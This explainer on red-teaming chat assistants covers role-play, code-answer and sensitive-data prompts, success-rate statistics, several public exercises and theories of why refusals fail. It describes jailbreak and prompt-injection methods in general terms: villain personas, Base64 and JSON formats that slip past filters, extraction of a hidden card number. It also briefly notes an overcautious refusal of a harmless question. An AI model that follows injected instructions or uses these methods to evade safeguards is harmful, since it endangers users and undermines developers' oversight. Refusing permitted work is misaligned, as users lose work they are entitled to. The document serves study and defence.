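# Role-play, code answers and requests for sensitive data as ways of red-teaming chat models

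## Chat assistants, their refusals and how red teams test them

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that a company has trained and deployed to answer users in conversation. Developers train these assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or for a stranger's home address. Red teaming is the deliberate search for cases in which that training, or another part of the system, fails, so that developers can measure and repair the failures. The name comes from military wargames, in which one team plays the enemy. Three of the oldest kinds of red-team prompt ask the assistant to play a malicious character, to answer in code instead of prose, or to reveal personal or confidential data.

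### Where refusals come from

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a model over a large amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Nobody can read that much, so insults, malicious programs and phone numbers printed next to names can all end up in it. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

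Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers typically first train the model on sample instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning). Then people or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Models mostly learn to refuse during post-training. For some requests, the sample answer is a polite refusal or the raters prefer one, and from many such cases the model learns a general tendency to decline similar requests.

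Post-training makes certain replies unlikely for the kinds of request it covered, but it does not delete what the model learned earlier, so a model that refuses to write an insult is still able to write one. Assistants also usually pick each token partly at random, so the same request can be refused on one try and answered on the next.

The system prompt and the safeguards around the model also affect what users of a deployed product see. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the application adds the user's words to these instructions and sends everything to the model as one input. The company may also add other safeguards around the model. In a 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training as one layer alongside access controls, offline monitoring and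 classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. Users often cannot tell which layer produced a refusal, and testing the model alone can give quite different results from testing the product.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets an assistant to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker. In prompt injection, the user is more likely to be the victim, because the hostile instructions are in material the assistant reads on the user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. For example, a restaurant's website might contain hidden text telling any AI to call the soup the best in town. If a user asks for a summary of the site and the assistant praises the soup as instructed, the injection has worked.

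Prompt injection works because trusted instructions and untrusted material reach the model as one stream of text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as a new form of an old computer security problem. Dziemian (2026) reports a contest in which 464 red teamers made more than 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

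The term "prompt injection" is used in different ways. NIST calls it "indirect" when the instructions are planted in outside material and "direct" when the user's own text overrides the operator's instructions. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024) likewise defines injection as overriding the developer's instructions, and its author admits to having misunderstood the terms at first. The narrower sense, hostile instructions in material the assistant reads, separates prompt injection from jailbreaking more clearly because it depends on where the attack comes from.

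People can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak when a company's reputation depends on it. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, even if the transcript looks striking.

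### The three families of prompt

Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models*, brought the three families together in a short February 2023 post for Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets. A trade article, OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT*, reprinted the post in full. The post presents two of the families as techniques: role-play attacks, for which it credits an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2022, and requests for an answer in code, which can expose a model's learned biases. Leaked personal information, such as social security numbers, appears there as an undesirable behaviour. (The concern was already around. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write test prompts for another and looked for leaked data among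 other harms.)

Role-play and code are ways of making a request, while personal data is something to request, so a single prompt can combine them. A success rate for "role-play" means little without knowing what the character had to produce. The post's vocabulary is also slightly dated. It uses jailbreaking as another term for red teaming, but red teaming is better used for the whole activity, which includes looking for failures that refusals were not meant to prevent.

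A role-play prompt asks the assistant to speak or act as a given character. A teacher might ask for a grumpy medieval innkeeper who complains about his guests, and the rude lines would be acceptable. A red team instead asks for a character who would say things the assistant normally declines to say. The unwanted result is harmful text, such as abuse of a real group of people or usable instructions for a crime. The instructions are just as usable when a character gives them. A villain who only sounds menacing is not a failure, though a careless scorer can easily count it as one. NIST classifies role-play under competing objectives, where the model's tendency to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse.

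Someone who wants a code response asks for a program or data structure instead of prose. A harmless case is a short function that takes a parcel's weight and returns the postage. The unwanted result can be a biased program, such as one that scores job applicants and takes points off for their sex. An assistant that would reject this view in conversation has then written it down as a rule. It can also be a program that does damage when someone runs it. In both cases the scorer has to work out what the code does, since the surrounding explanation may be perfectly polite. (Code is a different matter from disguised input, such as text in a cipher. NIST lists ciphers under mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities reach further than its safety training.)

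Red teams also ask for sensitive data, such as a private person's mobile number or a document the operator meant to keep hidden, to see whether the model discloses it. The accuracy of the reply matters here, as it does not for an insult, because an invented phone number discloses nothing about the person, although whoever really has that number may get unwanted calls. NIST notes that certain models have revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, but that the replies may attribute it to the wrong person.

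### Four places sensitive data can come from

If an assistant gives a user correct private information about a woman called Ana, the information could have come from any of four sources, and the reply alone usually does not show which.

The information may be memorised data, meaning training text the model can reproduce word for word. Ana's number appeared next to her name on some page in the pretraining text, and a prompt with the right opening words can make the model produce the rest. According to NIST, this works better the more the attacker already knows, and larger models are more susceptible.

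The private information may instead have been in the current context, which is everything the model can read during this conversation: the system prompt, uploaded documents, records fetched from a company's database, and notes saved from earlier chats (often called memory). The model can copy this information without having memorised it. NIST observes that a user can sometimes extract private information from the context simply by asking the model to repeat it.

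An assistant with a search tool can also look Ana up on the web and find her number on, say, a tennis club's contact page. Removing her from the training text would not prevent this. The question is then whether the assistant should fetch and pass on information that a determined person could have found alone.

Finally, the model can infer a fact from clues. If a user pastes in posts by Ana that mention a tram line, a steep hill and a school run, the model may work out her neighbourhood even though no text anywhere states it. Inference is of little use for phone numbers but works much better for a home town, an occupation or an illness.

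To tell these sources apart, a tester has to switch off search, empty the context and check whether the fact could have been in the training text. The fixes also depend on the source. Developers can filter training text, operators can keep secrets out of the context, and a search tool can have its own restrictions, but no one can remove an inference before the model makes it.

A disclosure is a failure only if someone meant to protect the information. NIST lists system prompt extraction as an attack, but Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them.

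### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person or a model) labels as having produced the unwanted output. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%.

Many studies use the same name for something else. They give each test request up to $K$ tries and count the request as broken if any try succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this down in roughly the following form, for $m$ requests, where $y_{it}$ is the reply to request $q_i$ on try $t$ and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise:

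$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

The two versions can be very far apart. Take a request on which each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. An assistant that refuses 98% of the time will therefore probably comply at least once if someone asks 100 times.

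Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how this misleads. An earlier paper had reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for an established one, but it had drawn 392 replies per request with its own attack and only one with the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, 50 times each with the randomness turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge.

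The formula assumes that $p$ stays fixed and that one attempt does not affect the next. Three tests of newer models allow a rough check. They measure prompt injection, but the arithmetic is the same. CAISI tried five attack tasks on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios. The last column below shows the formula's result for each single-attempt rate.

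| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Observed: at least one success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67% |

Repetition helps the attacker in every row, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are much harder than others. If half of all requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is 2%, but only about 49% of requests will have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts each. Using an average rate in the formula overstates the result whenever difficulty varies like this. An attacker who learns from each refusal has the opposite effect, since $p$ then rises as the attempts go on. Outside a test,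 repeated attempts also give the provider more chances to notice the attack.

The choice of judge affects the measured success rate at least as much as the number of attempts does. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks on three small open models in several ways. For an attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while a judge model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing counted 2.7%. In one batch of 50 replies, 31 only translated the request back into English. A third judge, a trained classifier, was stricter than the judge model on an attack built on nested science-fiction stories, counting no successes where the judge model counted 37.3%.

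Repeating a request gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, then with 100 independent attempts per request it will flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests, even if the assistant never fails. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes a different mix of false alarms and missed failures on each system, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

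Some recent work uses stricter criteria for counting an attack as successful. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tests Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests and counts a success only if at least four of five judge models agree. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), required a majority of three judges. It found that the two models resisted most attacks and that fixed disguises had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt over repeated tries.

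## What organised red-team exercises found

The Hugging Face post that brought the three families together is only partly right to credit role-play attacks to Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Anthropic's staff found those attacks in their own informal tests, but neither role-play attacks nor attacks involving code appear in the large dataset that hired testers produced. The findings of an exercise depend a lot on who takes part and what the organisers ask them to do.

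### Human and automated testers in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 US crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly". Workers chose their own topics. After each turn of a conversation, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated the whole attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The exercise produced a dataset of 38,961 attacks.

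Workers did not know which model they were talking to. There were four types, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters):

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to make it behave like a chat assistant
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- rejection sampling, in which the model with 14 examples writes 16 replies and a separate scoring model picks the two least harmful
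- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the assistant to write replies that the scoring model rates highly

The scoring model had itself learned from the workers' choices between pairs of replies.

On average, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Models that used rejection sampling were generally the hardest to attack, although their replies were often harmless only because they were evasive. The 14 examples made no clear difference, which surprised the researchers because the same examples had worked well on a fixed set of test prompts. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew according to the scoring model, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The scoring model's results are biased here because RLHF had trained those models to do well on that score.

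People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated them on the same scale as the original attacker. Ganguli and colleagues measured the agreement among all four with Fleiss's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $P$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The four raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.32, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half of all ratings were "yes", 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed on about three conversations in four. Agreement at that level is a weak basis for ranking two models whose success rates differ by a few points.

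Of the three families, only requests for personal data show up clearly in the dataset, as a cluster of 916 attacks, or about 2% of the total. Some of the addresses in the replies were invented. Ganguli and colleagues could not easily check other details, such as social security numbers, so they removed whatever their filter caught before publishing the data. They saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, even though the models were trained partly on Python programs. They could have suggested code in the instructions but wanted to leave room for creativity. Staff also found that the RLHF model would role-play a malevolent character on request and then write offensive text.

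The way Anthropic paid workers may explain some of the gaps. Those on Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working quickly, and some reused one template with different words filled in. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

A model can write many more questions than 324 people can. In the same year Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, write half a million questions for a chatbot version of itself. A smaller model judged 3.7% of the replies to be offensive. (The chatbot was the pretrained model with a written introduction in front of it, so this was not a test of refusal training.)

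DeepMind also had the training text, which outsiders usually lack, so the researchers could check directly for leaks. They counted a reply as a leak if it contained 13 consecutive words from a training document. They found 1,709 such replies, about 0.3%. Many were harmless, and 106 answered a question that asked for a quotation. In 821 cases, the passage occurred exactly once in the training text, which suggests that text need not be repeated many times for a model to memorise it.

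To look for contact details, the researchers generated 100,000 questions about each of four kinds of information and searched the replies for anything in the right format.

| Information requested | Replies containing it | Distinct items | Items found in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 |
| Social security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32, of which 31 looked fake |
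| Home addresses | 1 | 1 | apparently made up |

Most of the phone numbers and email addresses the chatbot gave were not in the training text. But 72 of the phone numbers appeared there exactly once, including real mobile numbers. The chatbot almost always gave rare numbers in the wrong context, for instance as its own number. Later researchers checked more systematically whether extracted data had been memorised, but this early test already distinguished real leaks from invented data.

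Automated testing can also miss failures. When Perez and colleagues trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40%, but most of its questions repeated one successful topic, with 78% containing the word "invisible". But automated testing also found failures that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 do not occur in an earlier dataset of attacks by human testers.

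### Hobbyists, hackers and a hidden card number

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, hobbyists began to share jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in the online discussions. The interviewees included software engineers, professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

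The researchers sorted what participants told them into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Role-play is one strategy, and similar ones include inventing a world with different rules. Another strategy, code, covers both disguised input and answers written in code. For example, one participant asked for database commands that would fill a table with a list of crimes. A well-known trick in which the assistant plays a late grandmother is listed under distraction rather than role-play, so two studies that both report on "role-play" may not be counting the same prompts. The participants' goals included leaked passwords and social security numbers.

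Interviews cannot show how often attacks succeed, and Inie and colleagues mostly avoided counting how many participants held each view. One participant complained about people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and conclude that the model is 12% toxic, even though they tested only one prompt.

In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people worked on 21 tasks over two and a half days, using eight models from companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that the most popular task, making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, drew 2,350 of the 17,469 conversations. A student told Michigan Public (2023) that he got the number by confusing the chatbot about his own name.

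The card task tested whether a model could keep a secret that was in its current context. It involved no memorised data and no real person's card. According to ITPro Today, more than half of the submitted solutions succeeded, both for this task and for one about gaining administrator rights on a fictitious company's network.

Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so this percentage mostly shows how often the graders agreed with them and overstates how often attempts succeeded. Across all tasks, graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. The slides give 45.39%, which does not match the counts they report. Accepted submissions made up only about 15% of all conversations.

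Longer conversations also succeeded more often in a 2024 contest to extract secret text, according to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024), which covers 137,063 chats against 44 defences.

Accounts conflict on how well role-play worked at DEF CON. ITPro Today wrote that the chatbots largely resisted familiar tricks, such as requests to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, which lists requests to role-play or write a story among the most successful strategies.

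Both could be right. Famous characters had been circulating for months, so developers had time to train models to resist them. Many of the 21 tasks required only a false statement, which a model may readily produce as part of a story, so a role-play prompt that succeeded at DEF CON was not necessarily a jailbreak. Graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty arithmetic and 61% for invented geography, but only 24% for getting a model to call one group of people less valuable than another.

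The models also differed in how well they were protected, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others a full product with extra safeguards. The published conversations do not show which was which. None of the tasks called for an answer in code.

### Coding assistants and agents

Code became the main subject in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge of 2024–2025, a tournament about secure software development with AI. *RedCoder* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from one of the sponsored teams, describes an automated red team that talks to a coding assistant over several turns and steers it towards writing code with security holes.

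A programmer might ask for a login page and get one that works but lets an intruder read the customer database. The crowdworkers were looking for other kinds of failure. The request doesn't look malicious, so the assistant has no obvious reason to refuse, and a judge that counts refusals would miss the problem.

Other exercises have tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Gray Swan ran a public challenge in which participants tried to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from agents with simulated tools. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or about 3.4%. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), AI judges scored the attempts first, and human experts could review appeals.

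These totals combine many techniques. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, held a smaller contest for more than 200 players. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* gives separate success rates for two types of task in that contest: about 82.5% for manipulating the model's output and 74.6% for extracting data. The tasks were puzzles meant to be solved, so these rates are not estimates for real products. About 98% of active players finished the first puzzle and 34% finished the last.

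Players regularly got past simple filters by asking for replies in JSON, a common data format, or in an encoding that turns text into other characters. A filter that searches replies for a secret word cannot find it if the model writes it in another form. A request for an unusual output format can therefore help someone extract sensitive data, even when the model would not have treated the format itself as a problem.

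### Finding failures and measuring how common they are

One successful attack proves that a model can fail, if the attack was judged correctly. A large collection of them also shows how varied the failures are. Anthropic's reviewers had 20 topic tags for the attacks they read, and they still often used "Other".

It is much harder to estimate from these results how often users will meet a failure. The exercises above produced failure rates of 35% (Anthropic's crowdworkers, by their own ratings), 3.7% (DeepMind's generated questions) and 3.4% (the 2025 agent challenge). They had different attackers, targets and definitions of success, so the drop from the first rate to the last does not mean that models became ten times safer.

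Suppose that prompts of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of everything users send, and that the assistant fails on them with probability $p_k$. The failure rate in use is then

$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

A red team can estimate the failure rate $p_k$ for each kind of prompt it tries, but estimating the shares $w_k$ requires records of ordinary use. If a kind of prompt works half the time but makes up one in a million requests, it adds one failure per two million requests. That may still matter a great deal if the result is a working weapon.

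Failed attempts also provide evidence, but only about the methods people tried. ITPro Today reported that at DEF CON, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 tries. If those tries were independent and alike, the method's true success rate is unlikely to be above about 0.5%. Anthropic's dataset contains no code attacks, so it gives no evidence of how the company's models would have handled them.

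Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the instructions given to red-teamers matter. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and had a model rewrite each for three areas of harm and three levels of detail. The same model then used each of the 45 versions to write 100 attacks, which the researchers ran against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts.

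Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Each exercise's original instructions already had or lacked these features, so some other difference between the five exercises could explain the results.

The researchers controlled the area of harm, and a typical change of area shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24. A typical change of target model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. If human testers react to instructions as this attacking model did, two companies could get quite different results from the same assistant just by briefing their testers differently. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

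Organisers can ask for better evidence. At the 2024 DEF CON event, 495 participants filed 200 reports of flaws in OLMo, an openly available model, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* explains that one lucky reply was no longer enough, and participants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce a bad output. This helps estimate $p_k$, but the shares $w_k$ remain unknown. Bounty programmes, which pay people to break one particular defence, answer a narrower question more clearly.

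### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's, DeepMind's and the one at DEF CON 31, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming covers, who should do it or what to report.

All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the problems had been fixed. A 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times. Feffer and colleagues argue that treating such a loosely defined practice as a solution to every risk comes close to security theatre.

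The critics also think that researchers spend too much effort on the wrong harms. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that the critics consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information and vulnerable code. On this view, red teams should worry less about rude role-play characters and more about code answers and requests for sensitive data. The low agreement among Anthropic's raters gives the argument some support. But people also disagree about privacy, for instance over phone numbers that are already public.

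Feffer and colleagues answer much of their own critique by conceding that, in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Anthropic also followed up on its exercise by using the workers' choices to train the scoring model behind the two most resistant types of assistant. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind described red teaming as one tool to use alongside many others.

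Supporters also defend public exercises for benefits that don't depend on producing reliable statistics. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) presents public participation as a way to make people aware of how these systems fail and to bring in communities' own concerns.

The criticism therefore applies much more strongly to using red teaming to certify that a system is safe than to using it to find failures. Feffer and colleagues do not propose giving up red teaming, but they want each red team to report what resources it used, whether it met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings and which other tests the system went through.

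## Explanations of the failures and evidence from inside models

A red team can find a prompt that works without learning why it works, but the reason affects which fixes will last. Training the model on one odd phrase can help if a role-play prompt succeeds because of that phrase, but if the prompt succeeds because the model follows almost any instruction, attackers will find other wording.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

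*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes of failure, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which NIST also uses to classify jailbreaks. Developers train an assistant to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a jailbreak creates a case in which they conflict. Suppose a user hides a harmful request in a page of rules for talking like a pirate. The model's training to follow instructions favours an answer, because each rule is innocent. Its training to continue text plausibly also favours an answer, because a polite apology is very unlikely to follow a pirate's opening words in the text it learned from.

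Mismatched generalisation occurs because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters and digits. Large models learned it from the web, but their safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests written in it. Wei and colleagues also count requests for unusual output formats, such as JSON, as mismatched generalisation.

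Role-play mainly exploits competing objectives, and answers in code mainly exploit mismatched generalisation. Real prompts often mix the two. Either failure can also lead a model to disclose personal data it would otherwise refuse to give, but neither explains why the model has the data. DeepMind's 2022 chatbot, which had no refusal training, leaked phone numbers.

Wei and colleagues tested their account by using it to design attacks. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, with 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' own red teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. Some of their results, all from 2023, are below.

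| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers also changed one part of the prompt at a time to see which parts mattered. GPT-4 answered seven of 32 requests (22%) when it had to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, and two (6%) when it had to begin with a plain greeting. With so few requests, that difference could be due to chance. Rules that forbade the usual wording of refusals had a clearer effect. GPT-4 answered eight requests under those rules and none when the researchers reversed them.

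Combining several methods worked best. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and on 93% of another 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing it. These rates count any reply that stayed on the subject, however poor the advice.

This is decent evidence that the two ideas help find jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they describe what happens inside the models, since other explanations might have suggested the same attacks. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' parameters or training data, and they call their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described their account as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of jailbreaks as poorly understood.

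On this account, competing objectives should persist in larger models, because the conflict comes from what developers train for, not from a shortage of data or parameters. The usual training objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so some trade-off against safety is built in. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, since a larger model learns more formats and safety training has to cover each one. The Base64 results fit this. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests, while GPT-4 understood them and answered a third of them.

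The role-play row shows the opposite, with GPT-4 more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt in the test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, although it also refused a harmless question asked in the same way. Developers can evidently make a model resist a family of prompts by training on those prompts. The resistance of recent models to fixed disguises does not refute the prediction that size alone would not help, because their developers changed the safety training as well as the size.

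### The assistant as one character among many

Another explanation is that models learn to represent many characters during pretraining. To predict the next line of a novel, a model needs to represent what a detective or a swindler would say. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in 2022 that language models infer properties of whoever is likely to have written a text. Shanahan and colleagues have since argued that role-play is a useful way to understand everything a chat model does, including its ordinary replies. On this view, the helpful assistant is also a character, which post-training makes the default while the others remain available.

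The idea can be written as a simple mixture. If $c$ stands for a character, $x$ for the conversation so far and $y$ for the reply, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

Suppose the assistant character refuses a certain request 99% of the time and a villain refuses it 10% of the time. If the conversation makes the assistant 98% likely and the villain 2%, the model refuses about 97% of the time. If a role-play prompt raises the villain's share to 60%, refusals fall to about 46%, even though the assistant character is as cautious as before. (No one has measured these numbers, and a real model need not switch so cleanly.)

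The character account is compatible with competing objectives, since the model takes on a villain's character by following an instruction to play one. But it also predicts that the choice of character matters, so a long list of rules for playing a saint should do much less damage than an equally long list for playing a smuggler.

### Why refusals may not carry over to code

Neither the pirate nor the villain explains why an assistant might write down in code what it would reject in prose. A common training method shows how this gap could arise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a way to train a model directly on pairs of answers, without building a separate scoring model. For one pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

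$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The symbols are:

- $x$ is the prompt
- $y_w$ is the answer that raters preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected
- $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this stage of training
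- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may move from the reference
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1

At the start, the two models are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Each training step makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have more influence on the step.

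In safety training, $y_w$ might be an English refusal and $y_l$ a harmful answer in English prose. An answer in code does not appear in the formula. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has only three possible replies to a harmful request. The table shows their probabilities before training and in two models that training might produce.

| Reply | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
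| English refusal | 10% | 60% | 84% |
| Harmful answer in prose | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| Harmful answer in code | 30% | 30% | 2% |

In both trained models, the refusal is six times as likely as the prose answer. The loss depends only on that ratio and the reference model, so it is the same for both (about 0.53 if $\beta$ is 0.1). Yet Model A gives the harmful code as often as before, while Model B has almost stopped giving it. If the prompt explicitly asks for code, the training pairs constrain the model even less, because they don't include that prompt either.

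Real models do carry some refusals over to code, because they use the same parameters for code and ordinary language. If training has strengthened an internal signal for "this request is harmful", the signal may also work when the answer has to be a program. The training loss doesn't guarantee this, so how far refusals carry over has to be tested. *CodeAttack* (2024) turned harmful requests into code-completion tasks and found that safety training carried over less well the further the code was from ordinary language. This is what mismatched generalisation predicts, at least for the models of that time.

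Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give more recent evidence about coverage, though of topics rather than formats. They used the loss above to train three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed. After training, the harmful answer rate was 29.7% on topics that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% on better-covered topics. Malware and cyberattacks made up only 2.1% of the training prompts, and the models still gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the test prompts on them. Some topics may simply be harder, but the gap is in the expected direction.

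The pairs also have to contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. Kumar and colleagues had a judge model check two popular public datasets. In one, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because raters had only picked the safer of two bad answers. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because raters had been choosing the more helpful answer.

Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of one model with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. After ordinary training on preference pairs, the larger versions gave harmful answers more often, as Wei and colleagues had warned might happen. But presenting the pairs in order of difficulty, with some further changes, kept the rate of harmful answers between 2% and 8% at every size. Each comparison used a single training run.

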